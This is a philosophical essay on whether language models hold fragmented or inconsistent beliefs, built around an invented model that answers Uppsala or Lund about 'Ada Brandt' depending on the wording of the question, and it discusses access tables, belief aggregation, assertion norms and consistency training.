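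The best-known example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines Lewis being asked which way is north. On Nassau Street he points across the street, but on the train he points along the track. When he wants to get from one to the other, he always sets off at right angles to the one he is on, as he would if they were parallel.

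Lewis behaves like someone with two ordinary maps of Princeton. Both show the street and the railway as parallel, but the maps differ on which direction they run. Lewis writes that the body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Nothing here suggests a belief that Princeton has an impossible layout, and it isn't clear what a person with that belief would do.

Someone can believe a claim and its negation without believing the contradiction if the two beliefs belong to different fragments. We can treat a fragment as the set of possible worlds (ways things could be) that it leaves open, and say that it entails a claim if the claim is true in all of those worlds. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker at one point relied on the principle that a person believes a claim if at least one of their fragments entails it. Let *P* be the claim that Nassau Street runs east–west. One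 of Lewis's fragments leaves open only worlds where *P* is true, and the other only worlds where *P* is false, so he believes *P* and also believes not-*P*. He doesn't believe "*P* and not-*P*", because no consistent fragment entails both.

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) accept that minds can be fragmented but reject Stalnaker's principle as an account of belief. As a rule of thumb, they use Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, which requires the fragments together to produce enough of the behaviour people expect from a believer. On their view, a model could have a divided store and still believe neither claim about Ada Brandt in the ordinary sense.

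### A table for Ada Brandt

Knowing which maps Lewis has isn't enough to predict where he will point. Someone else could have the same two maps but, unlike him, use the railway map on the street and the street map on the train. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an access table, in which each row pairs an elicitation condition with the information available to the agent in that condition.

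One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. If she were suspending judgment about the beard, she would hesitate. It is more accurate to say she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, but that also describes a witness who picks beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones. An access table distinguishes the two witnesses.

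Suppose a tester asks a model about Ada Brandt in four ways, in separate conversations and with greedy decoding:

| Elicitation condition | Answer available |
|---|---|
| "Where did Ada Brandt take her doctorate?" | Uppsala |
| "Which university gave Ada Brandt her doctorate?" | Uppsala |
| "Where did Ada Brandt take her PhD?" | Lund |
| "Which university gave Ada Brandt her PhD?" | Lund |

The two questions in the original example differed in both sentence structure and vocabulary, so they couldn't show which difference mattered. In these four rows, the answer depends only on whether the question uses "doctorate" or "PhD", so a user who knows this rule can predict the answer to a new question.

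Some rows may be empty. Elga and Rayo describe a man who can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but can't name the person in apartment 23-H. Similarly, a model might have access to "Uppsala" when a question uses the word "doctorate" but to no answer when it uses "PhD", in which case "Lund" would be a guess. The Copenhagen control can test for this too. If the model accepts Copenhagen as readily as Lund in "PhD" wordings, the "PhD" row is probably empty.

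The condition under which a model gives one answer rather than another can also be a task. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a chess player who can play brilliantly while sincerely advising his friends to make bad moves. A model could likewise put "Lund" in a table of Swedish chemists and "Uppsala" in the paragraph below it, in the same reply.

### When a table explains something

One objection is that an access table can describe any behaviour. If a tester tries ten wordings and the model always answers either "Uppsala" or "Lund", there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers, and a table with one row per wording fits all of them. It would fit a model that stored two coherent biographies as well as one that chose an answer at random for each wording.

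Elga and Rayo accept that rows this fine would only list the agent's dispositions. They want rows fine enough to cover as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. Egan adds that at least one pattern of behaviour should rule out explaining an agent's actions by its beliefs, and says that how to limit the rows is an open and urgent question.

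A tester can limit which patterns of answers a table can fit by deciding in advance to sort the model's ten wordings into "doctorate" and "PhD". A table that assigns one answer to each group fits only four of the 1,024 possible patterns. In two of these, the model gives the same answer to all ten wordings, and in the other two it gives one answer for "doctorate" and the other for "PhD".

A rule chosen after seeing the answers is much weaker evidence. If the model outputs "Lund" for three of the ten wordings, those three are one of 120 possible sets of three. A tester who checks 20 features of the wordings, each picking out a different set of three, has a one-in-six chance of finding a perfect match even if the three were random. The tester can settle the matter with new wordings. Suppose the tester writes ten more, five of them with "PhD", and the model outputs "Lund" for exactly those five.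 A model that output "Lund" for a random 30 percent of wordings would do this about once in 2,450 attempts.

A stable trigger isn't enough to show that the store is divided. "PhD" might only make the model lean a little towards Lund, as in the earlier example where one wording gave Uppsala a credence of 0.60 and the other gave it 0.48. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, allow for degrees of confidence by giving each condition its own credence function, and one could fill in the Brandt table that way. But two rows that differ so little hardly justify positing two bodies of information, whereas a switch from 0.95 to 0.05 would be a much better reason to do so.

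*Fragmented Justification* by Pillin (2026) compares models of fragmented belief with models of imprecise credence, which also represent one person by a set of credence functions. Imprecise-credence models are meant for people who have too little information for a precise credence. If the language model has an imprecise credence, the range from 0.48 to 0.60 applies under both wordings, whereas if it is fragmented, it has a separate credence for each wording.

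### Coherence and revision

A fragment is supposed to be a body of information, so a wording that elicits its university should also elicit its other facts. Suppose the Uppsala documents say that Karin Berg supervised Brandt, and the Lund documents say that Nils Holm did. A fragmented model should answer "Berg" when asked who supervised her doctorate and "Holm" when asked who supervised her PhD. If "PhD" only made the name "Lund" more probable, we would not expect it to make "Holm" more probable too.

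The tester should ask about the supervisor in a new conversation. Otherwise the earlier answer will be in the context, and the model can name a supervisor who fits it just by continuing the text coherently, even if its store didn't already link the two.

Existing results on coherence offer little support for fragments. In the earlier example of the railway in Maine, the model denied a fact that should have supported its answer. But that experiment didn't test rival accounts of the railway, so it's only weak evidence against fragments in cases like Brandt's.

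Egan's account of recognition and recall comes closer. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "of course". On this account, one fragment of her beliefs guides her answers to open questions and another guides her answers to yes-or-no questions. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues' retrained models gave only the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them.

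The models accepted incompatible answers in the *same* condition, when asked to check an answer, so that row of the table isn't coherent, even though the results at first look like a divided store with a stable trigger. Splitting the row into "asked to check the old answer" and "asked to check the new answer" could make each new row coherent, but the objection about overly fine rows applies to that split.

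The theory also has to explain how fragments stay separate as a person gets new evidence. If everything the person learned reached every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike and the division would disappear. Egan therefore expects new information to reach only some fragments. When a person notices that two beliefs conflict, a good response is to compare the evidence for them and drop the belief with weaker support.

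To test this, one could show the model both of its answers about Brandt and ask which is correct. A fragmented model should recognise the conflict and either settle on one answer or say that it can't tell. But models often change their answers when a user challenges them, so the test needs a control. The tester could tell the model that it also gave two answers about a chemist whose documents all agree. If the model abandons the right answer there too, its revision about Brandt shows little more than a tendency to agree with users.

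Even a well-reasoned revision normally lasts only as long as the conversation, because the model's parameters don't change. A new user who asks about Brandt's PhD will get "Lund" again, whereas a person who had sorted out the geography of Princeton would usually remember it. Correcting the network itself requires more training, and Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that the correction may work under only some elicitation conditions.

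A divided store can be useful. Egan argues that if some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, it can be rational to keep them from affecting everything else. Similarly, the division would be useful if the model used the forty Lund documents only when asked what they said. But whether a question says "PhD" or "doctorate" has no bearing on which documents are reliable.

### Separate stores, or only separate access

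An access table describes what information an agent can use in each condition, and Elga and Rayo say the rows needn't match parts of the mind. They compare access to ordering a book, where the customer cares that it arrives quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand. "Lund" could therefore be available under "PhD" wordings even if no particular set of parameters stores that claim.

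The philosophers Bendaña and Mandelbaum make a stronger proposal. *Do Whales Have Hair?*, by Sommer and Lombrozo, summarises it as the theory that people store beliefs in separate compartments in memory and check for consistency only within each compartment. Egan adds that tying fragments to the real structure of the mind limits how many a theorist can invent. It also means that evidence from inside a model can count for or against the theory. Researchers have found a few attention heads specific to each rival claim, but the claims seem to share most of their mechanism, so there is little support yet for separate compartments in this sense.

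*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access, the way a mind processes its representations. For a language model, this second explanation would mean that it has a single store but reads it differently depending on the wording. We can't tell which explanation is correct from a table of answers.

### Inconsistent beliefs in people

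It is surprisingly hard to show that people have inconsistent beliefs, as opposed to giving inconsistent answers. Sommer and Lombrozo propose three criteria:

- One person gives the inconsistent answers, with no chance to learn anything in between.
- The answers plausibly express real beliefs, not guesses.
- The person acknowledges the inconsistency.

Researchers asked 500 American adults sets of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. People could answer "I don't know", and a set with that answer never counted as inconsistent. Across all four sets in the experiment, 20.5 percent of people gave inconsistent answers when the question like the one about whales' hair came first, so that the relevant facts were less likely to come to mind, compared with 8 percent when it came last. When people saw their answers together,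 those who had been inconsistent were more likely to change one, usually in a way that could remove the conflict.

A second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether participants who gave inconsistent answers had merely reinterpreted a question. Someone might say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks are ducks, and that male ducks don't lay eggs, because they first took "all ducks" to mean all species of duck. Among people who gave inconsistent answers to ambiguous sets like this one, only 8 percent blamed their own answers, compared with 42 percent for sets like the one about whales. In total, 8 percent of participants met all three criteria, which Sommer and Lombrozo consider a conservative estimate.

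A language model meets the first criterion because its parameters don't change between questions. For the second, the tester can allow "I don't know" as an answer and compare the model with a twin trained without the Lund documents. The third needs a question like the one about ducks. For example, Brandt might have taken her doctorate at Uppsala and done the research for it at Lund. A model that can tell real conflicts from apparent ones should explain that those two answers are compatible, but admit that one of its conflicting answers about where she took the doctorate is wrong. A model that apologises equally readily in both cases fails the criterion, even if it sounds sincere.

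Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments are needed to explain their results. If fragments correspond to topics, all three questions about whales should belong to the same fragment. If fragments are as small as individual statements, they explain nothing. They suggest instead that beliefs are inconsistent by default, since nobody can check every belief against every other, and that people mostly correct conflicts between beliefs that come to mind together.

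This fits language models quite well. Nothing in pretraining requires the network to compare an Uppsala document with a Lund document. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* similarly argues that standard pretraining has no mechanism for critically reviewing the views a model picks up. If so, the contradiction about Brandt needs no special explanation, though the effect of "PhD" still does.

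### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

The fragments might belong to the many people who wrote the model's training text rather than to the model, which may be predicting what different authors would say. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one author, and the three types were equally common.

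Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labelling the authors. Of the articles it generated, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B, and the other 36 percent only with type O. The articles contradicted one another, but most were consistent with a single A or B author throughout. A probe identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it produced type A text 89 percent of the time.

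The network had therefore learned which claims go together, and its internal record of the author helped determine what it wrote. This is an unusually clean example of coherent bodies of information that guide output in different circumstances. But Andreas chose the sets of beliefs and made the authors stick to them. Real authors agree about some things and disagree about others, and Andreas notes that real models also contradict themselves within a single text.

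In the Ada Brandt example, the model might treat the word "PhD" as a clue to who wrote the text. If the Lund claim came mainly from English-language university websites that use "PhD", the model could answer as such a website would. One could test this by keeping the question's wording fixed and changing other clues in the prompt. Suppose the Lund documents also give Brandt's birth year as 1931 and the Uppsala documents give it as 1932. A model that infers an author should be more likely to answer "Lund" if the prompt mentions that she was born in 1931, even if the question uses the word "doctorate".

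An access table can represent this too, with the apparent author as the elicitation condition. But style alone may not be a good enough clue. In the experiment with rival biographies, wording the test sentence like a novel didn't generally make the model favour the novels' version.

### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

A model could also combine its authors' views into one view, and that view can be inconsistent even if every author is consistent. Suppose three biographers have opinions about whether Brandt took her doctorate at Uppsala (claim A) and whether she took it in 1960 (claim B).

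| | A: at Uppsala | B: in 1960 | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First biographer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second biographer | Yes | No | No |
| Third biographer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each biographer is consistent, but the majority accepts A, accepts B, and rejects "A and B". This is called the discursive dilemma. If a model matched the frequency of each answer and used greedy decoding, it would say that Brandt took her doctorate at Uppsala, that she took it in 1960, and that she didn't take it at Uppsala in 1960.

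A and B each have probability 2/3, and "A and B" has probability 1/3. These probabilities are consistent, because the probability of both must be at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The contradiction appears only when the model has to turn each probability into a yes or a no.

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, looked for this effect in models trained on the writings of simulated societies. Each simulated author ranked some of 200 objects, which we can think of as tennis players ordered by height. An author who believed that player 2 is taller than player 9 and that player 9 is taller than player 1 would also believe that player 2 is taller than player 1. The simulated authors wrote only what they believed, in an artificial language whose only relations were "taller" and "shorter", and their texts often drew conclusions from earlier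 sentences.

Betz and Richardson created 120 societies, each with 101,000 texts, and trained a separate model from scratch on each. The societies had 5, 15 or 25 authors, who agreed in advance on the ranking of between none and three quarters of the players. In half the societies, authors could compare only players ranked fairly close together, so readers had to infer the rest.

To measure a model's degree of belief in a comparison, they hid the relation and recorded the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this with the authors' vote ratio,

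vote ratio = (1/*n*) Σ *v*(*i*),

where *n* is the number of authors and *v*(*i*) is 1 if author *i* can state the claim, 0 if the author can state its negation, and 0.5 otherwise. The models' degrees of belief were close to the vote ratios when most authors had a view they could express, and further away when many didn't. Most models were also more extreme than the votes justified.

The models inherited the societies' inconsistencies, and some violated as many as one in five of the constraints that make "taller" transitive. Betz and Richardson found a similar inconsistency in a real model, which placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. The frequency of violations in a model correlated at 0.54 with the frequency in its society's votes. That is decent evidence that aggregation contributes to the inconsistency, but the frequency in the votes accounts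 for only about 29 percent of the variation between models.

Their definition of a violation is also quite strict. For three claims that can't all be true, it requires the two lower degrees of belief to add up to no more than 1. One of their examples of a violation is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. But ten consistent authors would produce those numbers as vote ratios if each rejected exactly one claim, with five rejecting the first, three the second and two the third. The numbers are also coherent as probabilities, which need only add up to 2 or less. Some of the reported violations may therefore be disagreements that the model represents accurately. The same researchers later repeated the analysis with credences, according to DebateLab@KIT.

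### Thinking the claims through

Betz and Richardson's remedy is inspired by reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls in which a person adjusts beliefs step by step until they fit together. At each of 600 steps, the researchers prompted a model with claims it strongly believed and let it continue writing. They kept the texts the model scored highest, hid the words for the relations, and trained the model to fill them in. They didn't check whether the texts were consistent before training on them.

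For societies with 15 authors, a lot of disagreement and a limited range of comparisons, the rate of violations fell from about 15 percent to less than 4 percent. Further training on the original texts gave no comparable improvement. The rate probably fell because the model had learned how to draw conclusions as well as what the authors believed. Starting from its own beliefs, it sometimes wrote a consequence that it gave a low probability, and training on that sentence changed the belief. The changes became smaller over time, and the models seemed to settle into a new state.

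This resembles the revision that fragmentation theorists expect when someone brings conflicting beliefs together, except that it changes the parameters and so outlasts the conversation. DebateLab@KIT also reports that a newly learned belief spread rationally through the rest of a model's beliefs only with this kind of self-training. But nobody in the simulated societies was right about the heights, so the experiments measure coherence, not truth. A model that thought through its beliefs about Brandt could end up consistently wrong, with Lund as her university and Nils Holm as her supervisor. The artificial language was also extremely simple, and Betz and Richardson leave open whether the method would work for a model trained on ordinary text.

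The discursive dilemma can't explain the original switch from "Uppsala" to "Lund", because it needs at least three connected claims, and two incompatible claims can't both have a majority. Aggregation could explain why a model names Uppsala as the university and Holm as the supervisor, if a different majority supports each answer. That would be evidence against the model holding a coherent fragment for each biography.

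Differences in the tests may partly explain why Andreas's network kept its authors apart while Betz and Richardson's models blended them. Betz and Richardson asked about one comparison at a time with no preceding text, so nothing indicated who was speaking and an average was the best prediction. Andreas looked at whole articles, where every sentence helped identify the author. A short question about Ada Brandt is closer to Betz and Richardson's test, with only its wording as a clue.

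### Who would be the believer

So far the believer has been "the model", which could mean at least three things. One is the trained network, a set of parameters used in many conversations. Another is a single conversation, which is one run of that network with its own history. A third is a persona, a character the network produces, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a chatbot to be.

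Andreas attributes beliefs only to the individual agents that a network represents in a given context. If a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, he sees no reason to expect the network as a whole to believe or disbelieve any particular proposition. On this view, an agent the network represents may believe that Brandt studied at Uppsala, but it makes no sense to ask whether the network itself does.

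If each conversation is a separate believer, the paraphrase test never shows that any believer is inconsistent. The tester puts each wording to the model in a new conversation, so the answers "Uppsala" and "Lund" come from two different believers. To find a divided believer, the tester would have to ask both questions in the same conversation, where the model's first answer is in its context and usually makes it more likely to give the same answer again.

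If the believer is the assistant persona, both answers seem to be its own, since users meet what looks like the same assistant in both conversations. But if "PhD" causes the network to imitate a different author, the assistant may not be the one who says "Lund". A different style or different opinions on unrelated matters would suggest such a change. If only the university changes, it's simpler to attribute both answers to one persona.

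Egan raises the same problem about people. A fragmented person is still one person, but one can imagine a body that one agent controls by day and another by night. He doesn't think it will be easy to say how divided a single subject can be. A network that answers thousands of users at once, with no shared memory between the conversations, is much closer to the hard cases than Lewis was.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that different outputs to two prompts aren't enough to show conflicting attitudes. The paper is about an AI agent that holds a belief while judging it unjustified, but the argument applies here too. An agent can assert something without believing it. To count as a belief, a state should serve as a premise in the agent's reasoning and guide what it does. If an agent answers "Lund" but then writes to the archive at Uppsala for a copy of the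 thesis, it probably doesn't believe its answer.

Agolli also proposes a double dissociation, a test that neuropsychologists use to show that two abilities have separate mechanisms. Researchers change the basis of one attitude and check that the other stays the same, then do the reverse. In Brandt's case, they might weaken the components that promote Lund and see whether only the "PhD" answers change, then weaken those that promote Uppsala and see whether only the "doctorate" answers change.

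With greedy decoding, however, a single weighted store would pass this test. Weakening Lund would change the "PhD" answers to "Uppsala" without affecting the "doctorate" answers, which were already "Uppsala". Weakening Uppsala would change the "doctorate" answers to "Lund" without affecting the "PhD" answers. The probabilities are more informative. Suppose Uppsala has a probability of 0.60 against Lund under "doctorate" and 0.48 under "PhD", and researchers reduce the contribution of the Lund components enough to shift the log-odds by 1 under "PhD". Uppsala then rises to about 0.72 under that wording. If there is one store, whose contents count equally under both wordings, Uppsala should also rise under "doctorate", from 0.60 to about 0.80. If the Lund claim has a separate store used only under "PhD", Uppsala should stay at 0.60 under "doctorate".

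## What the model's assertions are worth, and what repair changes

Most users ask a question only once, so a user who asks the model where Ada Brandt took her doctorate and reads "Ada Brandt studied at Uppsala" can't tell that another wording would have produced "Lund". Even if the answer is true, whether the model should have given it depends partly on which verdict about the model's beliefs is right.

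### Rules for asserting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out the main rules philosophers have proposed for when a speaker may assert something. The knowledge norm permits people to assert only what they know, and the belief norm only what they believe. The truth norm requires the claim to be true. The justification norm requires the speaker to have good grounds for the claim, but not to believe it.

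If knowledge requires both truth and belief, as most philosophers think, the first two norms give these results for Brandt:

| Verdict | Belief norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|
| Believes Uppsala | "Uppsala" is proper, "Lund" isn't | "Uppsala" is proper if the belief amounts to knowledge |
| Believes both | Both are proper | At most "Uppsala" is proper |
| Suspends judgment | Neither is proper | Neither is proper |
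| Divided store | Each is proper under its own wordings, if one fragment is enough for belief | At most "Uppsala" is proper, under the wordings that call on that fragment |
| No belief | Neither is proper | Neither is proper |

The second row seems to be a problem for the belief norm, because a model that believed both claims could tell one user "Uppsala" and the next "Lund" without breaking the norm. Its defenders usually answer that other rules govern what one may believe, so the model's fault would be holding both beliefs, not stating them.

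A model that lacks the belief can meet the justification norm more easily. Jennifer Lackey's example is Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution. When she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, she seems to speak properly, although she doesn't believe it. A model that suspended judgment could likewise properly say "Uppsala" if its hundred documents were independent, since they would then strongly favour Uppsala. But Mikkel Gerken's version of the norm requires speakers to be able to articulate their reasons. Stella could explain the evidence, but a model usually can't say which documents it learned a fact from.

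Researchers have also tested which norm ordinary people apply. In an experiment by John Turri, a collector wrongly believes that she owns a certain Rolex because her inventory lists it. Most participants said that she shouldn't tell a guest she has one, which supports a rule that requires truth. Later studies asked instead whether such a speaker was permitted to make the claim, and most participants said yes. According to the encyclopedia, the latest evidence favours the justification norm, though the question isn't settled. One of the later experiments found that people don't accept a hunch as sufficient grounds for a claim, and a probability of 0.6 for Uppsala seems closer to a hunch than to the evidence the collector had from her inventory.

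### True by luck

A woman walks into a café, looks at the clock and concludes that it is 4.35. She is right, but the clock stopped several days ago. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time, and many explain this with a safety condition: you know something only if you couldn't easily have been wrong about it. If she had come in ten minutes later, she would have read the same time and been wrong.

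The same condition seems to count against the model. Its answer "Uppsala" is true, but rewording the question without changing its meaning would have produced a false answer, so the model doesn't know where Brandt studied. By the knowledge norm, it shouldn't have asserted "Uppsala".

Many correct answers may have this problem. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 failed to repeat about a third of its correct answers under at least one paraphrase of the question. Not all of these answers were unsafe, because the model sometimes responded to the paraphrase with "I don't know", which isn't a false answer.

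If a model's training text contains no conflict and its wrong answers vary from one wording to the next, it is fair to reply that the model knew the answer all along but sometimes failed to recall it. People who know a friend's surname can still say the wrong one when they are tired, and nobody concludes that they never knew it. This reply is less convincing for Brandt, because if the model learned "Lund" from forty documents, that answer is a successful recall of something false.

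Even where the reply works, it doesn't help the user much. Some critics of the knowledge norm describe speakers who know what they assert but could easily have made the same assertion in a similar situation without knowing it. The norm permits such assertions, but the listener can't tell them from assertions made without knowledge.

Another reply is that safety depends on whether the facts could easily have been different, not on how the question could have been worded. In the café example, the time would have been different ten minutes later, whereas where Brandt studied stays the same however the user words the question.

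Arithmetic shows why this is too narrow. Suppose someone correctly guesses that 17 × 23 is 391. The product couldn't have been anything else, so the guess would count as safe if all that mattered was whether the fact could easily have been different. Defenders of the safety condition therefore usually ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false answer. Guessing could, and so could answering from parametric memory, if that counts as one method however the question is worded.

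Whether "Uppsala" is safe then depends on what counts as the same method. If the model has a single weighted store, "doctorate" and "PhD" questions draw on the same information, and the answer is unsafe. If the store is divided, "doctorate" questions might draw on a fragment that reliably gives Uppsala, and the answer could be safe for those wordings. But one can't define methods as narrowly as one likes. With greedy decoding, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, so if each prompt were its own method, every true answer would be safe, even a guess. The second reply therefore needs independent evidence that the model's store is divided.

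### Whether the model is the one asserting it

These norms apply to speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is one. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think chatbots can make assertions. Their outputs are arguably meant, in part, to inform people. They seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Like people who make assertions, they also defend and explain their claims, retract them when shown to be wrong, and mostly avoid contradicting themselves in the next sentence.

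The Brandt model meets the last expectation only within a conversation. It tells one user "Uppsala" and another "Lund" without retracting anything.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current language models can't make assertions. They say an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement because its outputs function only to be probable text. Later training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still can't make assertions unless people can sanction it.

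As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctioning requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody thinks the criticism is a sanction or the reading an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility could probably be bad for a system only if it were conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason to think current chatbots meet either condition.

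If they are right, a model could believe that Brandt studied at Uppsala and still be unable to assert it. The first condition is also harder to meet than it looks in a case like this. Users can learn how often a model is right, but a user who asks about Brandt only once won't see the inconsistency.

Williams and Bayne reply that such objections show only that chatbots have some features of asserters and lack others. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may only partly understand the word, other people's minds and the rules of conversation, but she is doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo, which they call proto-assertion. Proto-assertion fits well with in-between belief, since a model that answers "Uppsala" seven times out of ten might partly believe it and partly assert it. But the concept doesn't help the user decide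 how far to rely on the answer.

On another view, the company asserts things through its model. In Philip Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request is his even though she says the words. Williams and Bayne object that typical chatbot conversations have nobody in the father's role, and probably nobody at the company has ever thought about Ada Brandt. The view works better when an organisation endorses everything its system produces, as a police department might with automated traffic fines. A company that endorsed its chatbot's output in this way would have asserted both "Uppsala" and "Lund", and would have to answer for the contradiction.

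Butlin and Viebahn raise another problem for the proxy view. Someone who reads out a script for another person isn't asserting anything herself. A spokesperson with more freedom does assert what the other person thinks, but that takes the same mental abilities as any other assertion. Defenders of the view must therefore either accept that the chatbot only relays words or show that it has the abilities that were in doubt.

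One could also say that the model relays the testimony of the people who wrote its training text, which fits the origin of "Uppsala" quite well. However, a person who relays testimony can normally say whose it is, while training blends many documents and usually doesn't preserve who wrote what.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that a model's sentences mean anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that they are literally meaningless but thinks that users engage in make-believe in which the sentences have a fictional meaning. People can still gain knowledge this way, which Mallory compares to learning from a scientific instrument. On this view, a model that switches from "Uppsala" to "Lund" is like a bathroom scale whose reading depends on where one stands. Williams and Bayne object that the view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

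### Moore's paradox

A model that suspends judgment but answers "Uppsala" could truthfully add, "but I don't believe that." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such sentences can be true and yet seem absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models understand this. They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", spoken by an invented person. Overall, the models treated these as less sensible than ordinary sentences ending in "but that's okay" and more sensible than contradictions ending in "but it isn't", as people do. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable to the models.

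The models' answers also depended on whether Robin was asserting what she said. In one version, she reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet, without asserting it, and then adds her own comment. This raised the share of answers that accepted the sentence by an average of 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it. For the ordinary sentences, the same change raised acceptance by only 15 points without reasoning and 6 with it.

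The researchers then checked whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about what a speaker would say. First, the models rated how likely Robin was to say various things in different states of mind. In one, engineers have shown that a glass walkway is safe, but Robin can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models followed the belief norm here and expected her to say that it isn't safe, against her own evidence. (By that rule, Stella should teach creationism.)

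In a separate task, the models rated which states of mind Robin could have been in when saying one of Moore's sentences. They often accepted states in which, by their own earlier ratings, Robin wouldn't have said it. With reasoning switched on, each family of models accepted between 27 and 58 percent of such states. In the Qwen models and Haiku, more than 89 percent of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall the paradox as a rule about sentences and don't derive it from what speakers do.

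These judgments are all about Robin, so they don't show whether the models believe what they themselves assert. They do suggest a problem with asking a model, "Do you believe what you just told me about Brandt?" Answering "no" would complete one of Moore's sentences, so a model that has learned to avoid such sentences might answer "yes" whether or not it believes the claim.

### A confident contradiction

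In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that a model trained on contradictory text will answer differently depending on how the user cues it. He expects it to sound sure each time, because merging two confident claims produces "a confident contradiction, not doubt." Brette thinks that neither larger models nor better texts can fix this, since even the best scientific writing contains rival theories and claims that later work has overturned.

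He is right about the tone. If none of the hundred documents mentions any uncertainty about Brandt's university, nothing in them trains the model to hedge. But he overstates the case when he says that a model trained on contradictory text, such as a corpus that says both that the Earth is round and that it is flat, can't answer consistently. If one claim appears often enough compared with the other, ordinary rewording won't change the answer. Models can also learn to favour the kinds of source that usually agree with others. And scientific texts often describe the disagreements they contribute to, so a model can learn to report those disagreements. His argument is strongest for evenly matched claims whose conflict nobody has written about, such as those about Brandt.

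### Having the model reword the question

If a model sometimes recalls a fact under one wording but not another, it might do better with several wordings in its context before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tried this on a subset of SimpleQA. Each model wrote paraphrases of the question, then gave one final answer with all of them in context. The table shows before-and-after results for five of the seven models. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes questions a model didn't attempt.

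| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3% | 39.5 → 68.2% | 51.3 → 19.4% | 19 → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8% | 50.0 → 50.2% | 10.6 → 8.0% | 44 → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4% | 25.5 → 18.9% | 53.6 → 62.7% | 45 → 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1% | 2.4 → 21.8% | 97.2 → 77.1% | 17 → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0% | 48.3 → 76.3% | 49.0 → 19.7% | 5 → 5% |

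The researchers count this as an improvement for six of the seven models because the share of correct answers rose. But GPT-3.5 gave about nine more wrong answers for every additional correct one. It mostly replaced "I don't know" with guesses. GPT-4o, the only model that got fewer questions right, became more reliable when it did answer. Only GPT-4.1 clearly improved in the way one would hope, and its gain was small.

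GPT-3.5 got worse for a user who treats its answers as assertions, because most of its new answers were false. Those false answers broke both the truth norm and the knowledge norm, while "I don't know" would have broken neither.

### Training for agreement

Developers can also train a model to answer paraphrases alike. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models on multiple-choice questions paired with a paraphrase. The instructions told the model to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that it would choose the same option. Choi's consistency score comes from the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question:

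score = −log₂(average standard deviation).

A score one point higher therefore means half the spread. On general knowledge questions, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 2.186 to 2.629, which cut the spread by about a quarter. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. On mathematics, the model's score rose from 1.924 to 2.316, but its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent. Mistral-7B became more accurate but less consistent on mathematics.

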